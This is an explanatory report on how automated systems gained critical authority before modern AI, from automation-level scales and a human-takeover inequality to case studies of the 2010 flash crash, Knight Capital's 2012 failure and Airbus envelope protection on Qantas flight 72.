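# How automated systems gained critical authority step by step before modern AI

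## What it means for an automated system to hold critical authority

An automated system has authority when it can act without a person approving each action. A household thermostat has only a little, because if it sticks, somebody notices the cold and runs the boiler by hand. Pilots of the X-29, an American research aircraft that first flew in 1984, could not take over in this way. Its unusual wing layout made it highly unstable, and according to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021), its computers compensated by adjusting the control surfaces with up to 40 commands a second. Christian Gelzer, chief historian at the NASA centre that tested the plane, told CNN that if all three flight computers failed together, the engineers expected the aircraft to break up before the pilot could eject.

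Since the middle of the twentieth century, automated systems have gained authority over stock trading, airliners, power grids, missile warning, air defence, lending, welfare and the distribution of news. The X-29's engineers knew before the aircraft's first flight that nobody could fly it without its computers. In other cases, people sometimes realised how much they had come to depend on a machine only after an accident. Explaining how that happens requires a few specific terms, because everyday words like "control" and "automatic" are too broad.

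### Authority and what depends on it

Authority is the set of actions that an automated system can take without a person approving each one. It differs from capability, which is what the system could do if people let it. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of software that helps engineers run online services. They audited 22 systems that use language models and classed each by how it behaved in evaluations, rather than by what its makers intended. Fourteen only advised an engineer, six could investigate a fault but change nothing, and two could alter the service within narrow bounds. An adviser may diagnose a fault just as well as a system that repairs it, but only the second has permission to act. A built-in bound on what a system may do is called an authority limit, which in an aircraft might fix how far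 the automation can move a control surface.

An automated system has critical authority when its error or removal would do serious harm before people could take over. Error can be dangerous even when removal is not. If a company lets a program pay its invoices, switching the program off for a day would annoy some suppliers, but one bad batch overnight could empty the account. On the X-29, removal was also dangerous, because computers that simply stopped would have destroyed the aircraft as surely as computers that gave wrong commands.

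Whether a device holds critical authority depends on how it is used. A thermostat from a living room can spoil the stock by morning if it is moved to a vaccine store with no night staff. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue something similar about autonomy in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). They treat autonomy as a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation, and point out that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. So a system can become critical without being changed, for example when staff stop checking on it at night or a second system starts to rely on its output.

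### Whether people can step in

The human fallback is the group of people who are supposed to take over when the automation fails or meets a case outside its design. Whether they can do so depends on takeover time: the time a person needs to notice, understand and correct a fault, compared with the time the situation allows. Put as an inequality, a takeover works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{correct}} \le t_{\text{available}}$$

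If a home thermostat fails, someone has hours to step in. The X-29 aircraft's computers issued commands as often as every 25 milliseconds, which no pilot could have done in their place, so the designers used a machine as the fallback. Each of the three digital computers had an analog backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on, and if two failed, the aircraft switched to the analog set. NASA estimated that the remaining risk of total failure was about the same as the risk of mechanical failure in a conventional system.

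The inequality also helps in thinking about remedies. Training and clearer displays shorten the left-hand side. An authority limit usually lengthens the right-hand side, because a system that can move a surface only a few degrees, or spend only a limited amount in an hour, takes longer to do serious damage.

Where the inequality fails and people remain the official fallback, their control is nominal, meaning that they have a formal right to overrule the system but are unlikely to use it because they lack the time, information or skill. Operators lack information when they see only what the system reports. They lose skill when they have no occasion to practise, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the ironies of automation. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that the previous 15 years of automation had produced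 more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Such a job satisfies any rule that a human must be in charge, but it is much harder to find out whether that human could do anything useful in an emergency, and an organisation can go a long time without checking.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale for dividing work between a person and a computer comes from research on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people could remotely operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. They did not believe that anyone could yet build a fully autonomous machine for such demanding work. Johnson and colleagues recount that the pair saw intermediate degrees of automation as a way to get some of the benefits of full autonomy. Later authors condensed the original three-page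 table into ten lines. The right-hand column here describes what each line leaves to the person.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | Choosing among those few, and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking the suggestion or leaving it |
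| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving |
| 6 | Waits a limited time for a veto, then acts | Objecting in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Knowing to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own program calls for it | Possibly hearing nothing |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Authority in the sense defined above appears to start at level 6. Moving there from level 5 might take only a few lines of code, but an operator who is distracted or asleep then lets the action through instead of blocking it. From level 7 upward, the operator finds out afterward, if at all, so control depends on whether anyone can undo what the system did.

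Sheridan and Verplank meant their scale to describe the automation of a single step, not a machine's overall power. The title of their original table, which Johnson and colleagues quote, limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. A thermostat and the X-29's flight computers both rank near the top of the scale when judged on their one step. The scale does not measure how serious the consequences are if that step goes wrong.

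Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by separating a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A smoke alarm gathers and analyses information but leaves the choice and the action to the people in the building, whereas a sprinkler performs every stage itself. The X-29 needs two profiles because its computers handled every stage of keeping the aircraft stable, from sensing its attitude and speed to moving the control surfaces, but had no part in deciding where to fly.

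This locates automation better than a single number does, though critics remained. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected that a one-dimensional scale can represent only situations in which more automation means less human control. He proposed two separate dimensions and urged designers to aim high on both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the idea and describes two opposite ways to fail: heavy automation with weak human control, and heavy human control with too little automation. The X-29 supports Shneiderman's argument. With computers correcting the aircraft constantly, pilots had excellent control response at up to 45 degrees angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air), higher than in comparable fighters. But his two dimensions leave out the pilot's dependence on those computers. If they had failed,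 the pilot would have lost control too, so a system can combine high automation with high human control for years and still have no fallback.

Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers replying to a colleague, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds no clear line between automatic, automated and autonomous machines, partly because one machine can combine functions with different degrees of autonomy. The word "automated" can cover all three, as long as one asks each time which actions the machine takes alone.

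### An adviser that decides

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job, and a program picks the ten best for a recruiter to interview. The program is at level 3 because it narrows the options and a person makes the final choice. But the program has already rejected 490 applicants. If it marks down everyone with a gap in their work history, the recruiter will never meet those candidates, and she won't be able to tell from the ten files that they were excluded.

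Fetching options seems a humbler function than selecting one, but Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power if the fetcher can filter the options and the receiver has no other way of knowing what they were. The receiver's access to other information matters a good deal, because a recruiter who can open the other 490 files, and who reads thirty of them at random each time, would eventually notice the missing candidates. Without that check, the program leaves files out with nobody's approval, so it has authority over that action whatever its place on the scale. Authority therefore starts at level 6 only if the person at the lower levels can see what the computer left out. A program can also act entirely alone without deciding anything important, as when it sends each applicant an automatic acknowledgement.

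### How authority grows

Sometimes people openly grant a system critical authority, as they did with the X-29 aircraft. The US military's research agency and the Air Force asked for proposals in 1977, Grumman won the contract in 1981, and the design made the aircraft dependent on its computers from the start. Because this dependence was explicit, engineers could estimate the risk in advance and build analog backups. An open grant of authority can still be a mistake, but it is clear when it was made and who is responsible for it.

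Authority can also grow by incremental transfer, through a series of changes that each look too small to need a fresh decision. The incentive is to save money. The engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013) quotes a passage in which Parasuraman and colleagues describe designers who automate every subsystem where automation pays and leave the operator to manage the rest. They warn that optimising each subsystem does not typically optimise the whole. In the hiring example, the program might begin by sorting applications by date. An update flags missing documents, another ranks the candidates, and a later one hides everybody below tenth place, which by then looks like a minor change to the display. Each change has a sound local reason, but together they let the software reject 490 people without anyone having decided that it should.

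An automated system can gain authority without any change to the system itself if people stop checking its output. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias. For example, a recruiter who reviews thirty applications rejected by a screening program each week and finds no mistakes may start reviewing ten, then none. The program's official role stays the same, but no one is reviewing its rejections. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the levels that American regulators use for self-driving features, quotes the underlying standard as saying that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer intended. A level can therefore describe a system's design accurately and still be wrong about how people use it.

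The program gained authority even though the recruiter kept her right to look. She may well be to blame for the lapse, but what happens when the program errs depends on whether anyone would catch the error, and a person who approves results without the time, information or skill to refuse them catches very little. Such lapses are not always careless. Checking takes time, and a long run of sound results is real evidence that a system works. But that evidence stops accumulating once people stop checking. If the mix of applicants shifts the following year, the recruiter's confidence rests on files she read before the shift.

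In practice the routes mix, since a system that was openly granted authority can gain more through small extensions, and people can then stop checking it. Each route leaves different evidence for an investigator to work from. An open grant leaves a contract or a regulation. Small extensions leave many change records, none of which has to show the total authority gained. When people stop checking, the only evidence may be a falling number of overrides, and only if somebody counted them. Theories of organisational drift, which describe how groups come to treat growing departures from their own standards as normal, are relevant to both small extensions and the loss of checking.

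### Four questions for every case

An autopilot and a credit score have little in common as machines. The transfer of authority to each becomes comparable through the same four questions:

1. What were the steps?
2. What could the system do without a person after each step?
3. Could a person still have intervened in time?
4. Who recognised the change, and when?

Any starting point for tracing these steps is slightly arbitrary, because most automation replaced earlier, simpler automation. To learn what a system could do alone, we have to look at how it behaved in use, as the recruiter's case shows, because manuals and automation-level numbers describe how it was meant to work.

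Whether a person could have intervened is the hardest question to answer fairly, because it concerns something that did not happen. Answering it requires an estimate of both sides of the takeover inequality for the people on duty, with the displays and training they had. An investigator who already knows the fault finds it quick to understand, and so tends to underestimate $t_{\text{understand}}$ and judge the operator too slow. Recognition of a transfer of authority can also come years before any action, because the first person to notice may be a technician or an outsider with no power to reverse it.

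In this report, "before modern AI" refers more to a kind of system than to a period. These systems, such as autopilots and credit models, each do a single task, and most run on fixed rules or statistical models. Feed ranking, the software that orders posts and news items on a social network, is a borderline case. It also has a single task, but it uses machine learning: engineers fit its behaviour to data, so nobody can work out what it will do by reading a list of rules.

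## Trading algorithms in the stock market

The first computers to handle orders at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) relayed them but made no trading decisions. From 1976, its Designated Order Turnaround system let brokers send small orders electronically to the specialist, the dealer on the trading floor who ran the market in a particular stock. The specialist still filled them by hand. A successor, SuperDOT, carried larger orders from 1984. Fast delivery made program trading practical. A firm could now sell a basket of several hundred stocks with one instruction, where previously its brokers had to walk an order to each specialist's post.

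Some program traders of the 1980s ran portfolio insurance, a strategy marketed to pension funds as a way to limit their losses. Using a formula, they sold a fund's stocks, or futures contracts that track a stock index, as the market fell. For example, the formula might set the fund's stockholding at 60% of its money today and 50% if prices dropped by a tenth. Each sale pushed prices lower, which triggered another sale. One fund's sales barely move the market, but by October 1987 funds with tens of billions of dollars were following similar formulas. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss.

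A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady put much of the blame for the October 1987 crash on mechanical selling, regardless of price, by a small number of institutions. Economists still argue about how much portfolio insurance, which used formulas to sell as prices fell, contributed to the crash, since prices also collapsed in countries where hardly anyone used it. Traders placed the orders that the formulas called for, so people could in principle have stopped the selling. In practice, printers on the exchange floor fell so far behind that many sellers did not know whether their orders had gone through. In 1988 the exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halted trading across the market for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day.

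### Rules that paid for speed

Over the next two decades, several unrelated changes made fast trading more profitable. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the Order Handling Rules. These required dealers to publish certain customer orders, along with any better prices they had posted on private electronic networks. Investors could now compare the networks with the established dealers, and a network could win their business by filling orders faster.

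In 2001 the exchanges switched from pricing in fractions to pricing in cents. The smallest price step had been a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, and a dealer who bought at one step and sold at the next earned that much per share. With a one-cent step, the same dealer needed more than six times as many trades to earn the same income. Traders could also move ahead of earlier orders more cheaply. Electronic markets commonly rank orders by price and then by time of arrival, so a later buyer could move to the front by offering a cent more, and the trader who had been first had to react quickly to regain the place.

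The SEC's Regulation NMS (2005) had the most direct effect on the NYSE. It required trading venues to have procedures to prevent trade-throughs, which are trades at a worse price than another venue was displaying. The protection covered only quotations that a computer could fill automatically (SEC, 2010). Other venues could therefore ignore a better price on the NYSE floor if a specialist had to honour it by hand. The NYSE traded mainly by hand until October 2006, when it began to offer fully automated access to its displayed prices.

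Between January 2005 and October 2009, the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%. Over the same period, the exchange's average time to fill a small order that could trade at once fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. The average number of daily trades in those stocks, across all venues, rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268.

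Exchanges also sold speed directly by renting out space for traders' computers beside their own and offering data feeds that arrived a few milliseconds before the public one. Many paid a rebate when a trader's waiting order was filled, so an early place in the queue was worth money. High-frequency traders built their business on these services and rebates. The SEC noted that the term had no settled definition, but the firms given that name traded with their own money, placed huge numbers of orders, canceled most of them (often within a second) and tried to end each day holding almost no shares. On many venues they had largely replaced the specialists and dealers, who had formal duties to the market.

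Algorithmic trading is broader than high-frequency trading and covers any trading in which software decides how to place orders. A pension fund that uses a program to sell shares slowly over an afternoon is trading algorithmically but not at high frequency. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, an investor can pick such an algorithm from a drop-down menu with a few clicks and set, for example, the period for the trade and its maximum share of total volume.

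Published estimates usually cover only high-frequency firms, so they understate how much trading software carries out. In January 2010 the SEC found that estimates typically put those firms at half of US share volume or more. The consultancy Tabb Group put them at 61% in 2009 and later at 51%, according to WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*. The best recent figure, from Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined*, is close to 45% of volume in 2025 for high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers combined. The categories differ, so the figures do not prove a decline. Total volume has also grown greatly, reaching a daily average of 17.6 billion shares in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026).

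### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, worry about Greek government debt had pushed US share prices down and buyers were scarce. Standing orders to buy E-Minis, electronic futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The main account of what happened next is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The commissioners expressed no view on it. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's executive summary.

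At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. In a sale at least as large within the previous year, it had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used one algorithm, which aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The company could have limited the algorithm's authority by setting a minimum price or a minimum duration, but it set neither, and the sale finished in about 20 minutes.

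Tying the selling rate to volume creates a feedback loop when fast traders resell what they have just bought. Take some invented numbers. Everyone else trades $B = 10{,}000$ contracts a minute, and each contract that the fund sells changes hands $m$ times within the minute, counting the fund's own sale. If $S_t$ is the number of contracts the fund sells in minute $t$, then

$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(B + m S_t)$$

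The fund's sales per minute then depend on how often the fast traders pass each contract on:

| Minute | No resale ($m=1$) | Five trades per contract ($m=5$) | Ten trades per contract ($m=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,439 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 3,095 |
| Eventual rate | 989 | 1,636 | 9,000 |

Demand from people who want to keep the contracts is the same in every column. The extra volume comes entirely from resale, so it doesn't mean the market can absorb more, but the algorithm sells faster anyway. If each contract is traded more than about 11 times (1 divided by 0.09), the selling accelerates without limit.

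The fast traders probably bought much of the first batch and built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them while trading nearly 140,000, over a third of all volume. The algorithm responded by selling faster. Its sales, together with those of the fast traders and others, drove the E-Mini down about 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, and ended with only about 200 more than they had started with, which the staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares.

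The loop was weaker in practice than the 9% rule implies. If 140,000 contracts were a third of the volume, the total was roughly 420,000, and 9% of that is about 38,000. The algorithm sold only about 35,000 contracts in the whole 13 minutes from 2:32 to 2:45, so it must have fallen well short of its target when volume peaked.

### Why a five-second pause worked

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Its safeguard, Stop Logic, stops trading when filling a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) would move the price beyond a fixed range, which is six index points for the E-Mini. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, traders can then enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade takes place until an auction, like the one that opens each trading day, sets a new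 starting price.

The pause interrupted the chain of forced sales and let buy orders accumulate, so when trading resumed, sellers did not have to keep lowering prices to find buyers. Misunderstood Finance (2010) includes a statement in which the exchange credits the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the rally. An exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed and began to rise soon afterwards. The main change was that buyers had returned, since the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, more than twice as fast as before the pause.

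Most people cannot study a market and reach a decision in five seconds, so the pause probably helped software and traders who already wanted to buy more than it helped anyone who needed to work out what was wrong. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough if major news had caused the fall.

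Automatic pauses did damage in the stock market because each firm stopped on its own and left the others with fewer people to trade with, whereas the five-second halt in the E-Mini market had applied to everyone at once. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 many of these systems stopped at the same time. Each firm's staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades and whether there had been some catastrophe they didn't know about. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only some of their stocks. Others withdrew. With so few firms still trading, some orders hit stub quotes, placeholder prices that dealers posted only to meet their obligation to quote, and shares changed hands for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. The exchanges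 later cancelled the trades made at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level, over 20,000 of them in more than 300 securities.

### Disputes over the cause

The brokerage Themis Trading blamed the fast traders' hot-potato volume rather than the fund's order, arguing that this volume drove the algorithm to sell so quickly. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the feedback loop needs both a seller that speeds up as volume rises and traders who inflate that volume.

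Kirilenko and colleagues tested the fast traders' role with transaction records from more than 15,000 accounts. They used the three days before the crash to identify accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. They compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. The relationship was nearly the same during the fall as on the calm days for the High Frequency Traders, but it changed significantly for the slower Market Makers.

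The fast traders seem to have behaved as they always did. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500, while net sales by investors building up a position were about 30,000. Traders whose pattern fits arbitrage bought most of those contracts. This counts against the idea that the fast traders panicked or their machines malfunctioned. It doesn't clear them of blame, because they also normally traded ahead of price moves. Over the three earlier days, they accounted for 57.7% of aggressive buying just before price rises, compared with 34% of aggressive buying overall.

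The study is not independent of the official account, because the regulators' staffs drew partly on an early version of it. Kirilenko and colleagues caution that prices and holdings influence each other, which rules out simple conclusions about cause. They could also see only orders that led to a trade, so their data left out orders cancelled before trading. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large E-Mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on 6 May. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still in dispute. The behaviour of the fund's algorithm is also disputed. The data company Nanex argued that the algorithm never sent orders that would trade at once, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen, in a study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its orders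 were market orders, which trade at once. The other half were limit orders, which had to wait for a buyer at their price, and this may explain why the algorithm fell behind its target.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's order-routing software malfunctioned, and the firm's staff could not stop it for 45 minutes. Knight, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, had prepared the software for a new NYSE programme that started that day. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

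The old code, Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares bought or sold until the order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting function elsewhere in the system and never retested Power Peg after the change. The new software in 2012 reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new software to only seven of the eight servers. Knight's procedures did not require a second person to check.

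When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, where the reused flag activated Power Peg. Because no counter stopped it, the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, which left it with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks. It lost more than $460 million.

Noticing the problem was the easiest step in the takeover inequality. Senior staff saw positions building up when the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., before the opening, an internal system had sent 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read such messages. Understanding the problem took much longer, because the positions had landed in an account that mixed trades from several sources. The account had a limit of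 $2 million, but the system did not stop orders when Knight passed it. Staff then tried to correct the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, but this made Power Peg run on those servers as well.

Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the losses, but Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so, and they tried to repair it while it traded. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

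### Halts, price bands and checks before the trade

The circuit breakers introduced after 1987 did not trigger on 6 May 2010 because the overall index had not fallen far enough. From June 2010 the SEC approved breakers for individual stocks, which paused trading for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes. Price bands replaced these from 2013. Exchanges now refuse trades outside a moving range around a stock's recent price, and they pause the stock if it stays at the edge of that range. Regulators also banned stub quotes and clarified when exchanges would cancel trades, since uncertainty about cancellations had made some firms reluctant to trade during the crash. The market-wide breakers now trigger when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% and 20%, and they stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

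The SEC adopted another safeguard, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the market to block erroneous orders, and orders beyond preset financial limits, before they leave the firm. Chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule was in force when Knight's system failed. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it, but had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed a certificate that mentioned only "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

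These measures limit what trading software may do or stop it for a while, but none returns trading to people. When a halt ends, the same programs resume. A halt gives staff a few minutes to look for a fault, which would have helped at Knight, but they could not run the market by hand in the meantime. Even the firms that switched to manual trading on 6 May 2010 had to limit it to some of their stocks. The specialists who once did this work are mostly gone, and the high-frequency firms that replaced them are largely free to stop trading when conditions turn bad.

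### Who decided, and who warned

Software came to run the stock market without any single body deciding that it should. In 1975, Congress called for a national market linked by communications technology. The SEC wrote rules on the display of orders and on trade-throughs, mainly to get investors better prices. Exchanges automated to keep their customers, brokers sold algorithms, and each fund chose its own settings. Most of these steps had a sound reason. Competition among fast traders can narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, which saves ordinary investors money. But none of the steps required anyone to consider who would trade if the software stopped.

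Some people raised the question before the flash crash of May 2010. In 1988 Brady's task force had shown that a few institutions following formulas could overwhelm the market, though those formulas reacted to price and the one in 2010 reacted to volume. In August 2009 Senator Ted Kaufman urged the SEC to review how the market had changed. In January 2010 the SEC requested comments on the change, which it described as the result of a decades-long trend. It asked whether high-frequency firms provide more or less liquidity (readiness to buy and sell) in times of stress, and whether they should have formal duties like those of the dealers they had replaced. Comments were due on 21 April 2010, fifteen days before the crash.

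## Autopilots and fly-by-wire protection in airliners

Unlike stock-trading software, an airliner's automatic controls need a regulator's approval before the aircraft can carry passengers, so the steps by which they gained authority are unusually easy to date.

In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands in the air while gyroscopes kept his aircraft level. By the 1930s airliners carried autopilots that held a heading and kept the wings level, and later models also held altitude. These devices relieved pilots of a tiring task, and a pilot who saw one drift could switch it off and fly by hand. Later autopilots could follow radio beams towards the runway, and in the 1960s regulators began to certify automatic landing. In the early 1980s the Boeing 757 and 767 brought flight management computers into wide use. The crew typed in a route, and the computer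 worked out the track, the most economical speed and when to start descending, then directed the autopilot. Pilots could now spend hours supervising while the computer carried out the plan.

In nearly all these aircraft, a pilot who switched off the autopilot still moved the control surfaces through cables and hydraulic valves. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner to put digital computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. Even with the autopilot off, the pilot moves a sidestick, a small lever beside the seat, and computers determine how far to move the elevators (the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose) and the ailerons (the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft). In ordinary flight, pulling the stick sets how sharply the aircraft should curve upward, and the computers move the elevators by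 whatever amount produces that curve.

### Limits in normal law

The A320's computers also have the authority to keep the aircraft within set limits, even against the pilot's input. This function is called envelope protection and, unlike an authority limit, it restricts the pilot.

How much protection the pilot has depends on the control law, the set of rules that the computers are applying at the time. Normal law applies when everything works. The computers switch to alternate law after certain failures, and to direct law after more of them. The main limits on the A320 are these:

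| | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to +2.5 g, flaps retracted | Same limits | No limit |
| Bank | 67° | No limit | No limit |
| Pitch | 30° up, 15° down | No limit | No limit |
| Angle of attack | Held below the stall | Nose-down tendency that the pilot can override, plus a stall warning | Stall warning only |

Load factor is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight, so it is 1 g in level flight. The bank and load limits fit together. In a level turn at bank angle $\phi$, the wing must produce a load factor of

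$$n = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}$$

which comes to about 2.56 at 67°. A steeper level turn would exceed the load limit anyway. If the pilot releases the stick beyond 33° of bank, the aircraft rolls back to 33°, where a level turn needs only 1.19 g.

The angle-of-attack limit varies with speed and flap setting because the angle at which the wing stalls does. Beyond the stall angle, air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and lift falls. In normal law, the computers keep the wing below that angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In direct law, the elevators follow the stick without this protection.

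### Hard limits and soft limits

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with limits that pilots can override. Past about 35° of bank, the control wheel resists and the aircraft rolls back if the pilot lets go, but a pilot who keeps turning it can bank further. Near a stall, the control column becomes harder to pull back.

Supporters of Airbus's hard limits point to emergencies in which the pilot has no time for precise control. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the maximum lift from the wing. Without that protection, the pilot has to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling, and may pull too little or too much.

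Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985. The crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, about twice the load that Airbus's normal law allows, and landed the badly damaged aircraft with everyone alive. A hard limit might have left them too little room to recover. Airbus's supporters can answer that a bank limit would probably have prevented the roll that began the dive. The disagreement is about whether the pilot or the computers are more likely to understand what the aircraft is doing in an emergency. Both designs settle this in advance, although the answer can differ from one emergency to the next.

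Airlines, unions and regulators argued publicly over the A320. French unions went on strike because it was flown by two people, without the flight engineer carried on older airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote special conditions for the aircraft because its existing rules did not cover fly-by-wire controls. In June 1988, weeks after the first deliveries, an Air France A320 flew low and slowly over an airfield at Habsheim during an air show and crashed into the trees beyond, killing three of the 136 people on board. Investigators blamed the low, slow flight and the late application of power. The captain blamed the aircraft, which had not climbed when he pulled back. By then the wing was close to its maximum lift, so a steeper angle would have caused a stall. A French court still spent years deciding whether the captain or the aircraft had been in control.

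### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330, a larger aircraft with similar control laws, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its computers twice pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight in *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011).

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | One of three air data units starts sending false values |
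| 2 | The autopilot disconnects and the captain takes over |
| 121 | The nose drops abruptly, reaching 8.4° below the horizon |
| 123 | The aircraft begins to respond to the captain's stick |
| 144 | The descent ends, 690 feet below cruising altitude |
| 282 | The nose drops again, to about 3.5° |
| 285 | The computers switch to alternate law for the rest of the flight |

The first dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain immediately made the right correction by pulling back on his stick, but the computers kept it from affecting the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first dive and about 2.8 seconds in the second.

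The fault lay in how the computers filtered the angle of attack. The A330 has three sensors for it, one on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. For most measurements the computers used the middle of three values, which reliably ignores one bad reading. But in a sideslip, when the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors could err in the same way, making the middle value wrong even if the left sensor was correct. So for this measurement the computers averaged sensors 1 and 2 and used sensor 3 as a check.

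If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the discrepancy lasted more than one second, they discarded that air data unit for the rest of the flight. The gap came at the end of the 1.2 seconds, when the computers accepted the next reading without comparing it with the others. A brief false spike could start the clock, and a second spike could then pass if it was present when the clock ran out. On flight 72 the true angle was about 2.3° and the false reading was 50.6°, so the computers arrived at

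$$\frac{50.6 + 2.3}{2} \approx 26^\circ$$

At that angle the aircraft would have been stalling, so the stall protection moved the elevators 4° to lower the nose. A separate function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6°. A larger false reading would have done less harm, because if the average had passed 30°, which needed a spike of about 58°, the computers would have switched to alternate law, leaving only the 6° movement.

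Limits on the computers' authority kept the accident from being worse. Together, the two functions could move the elevators only about 10° in those conditions. Close to the ground, the high-speed function did not operate, and below 500 feet the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, longer than any such spike could last. In Airbus's simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

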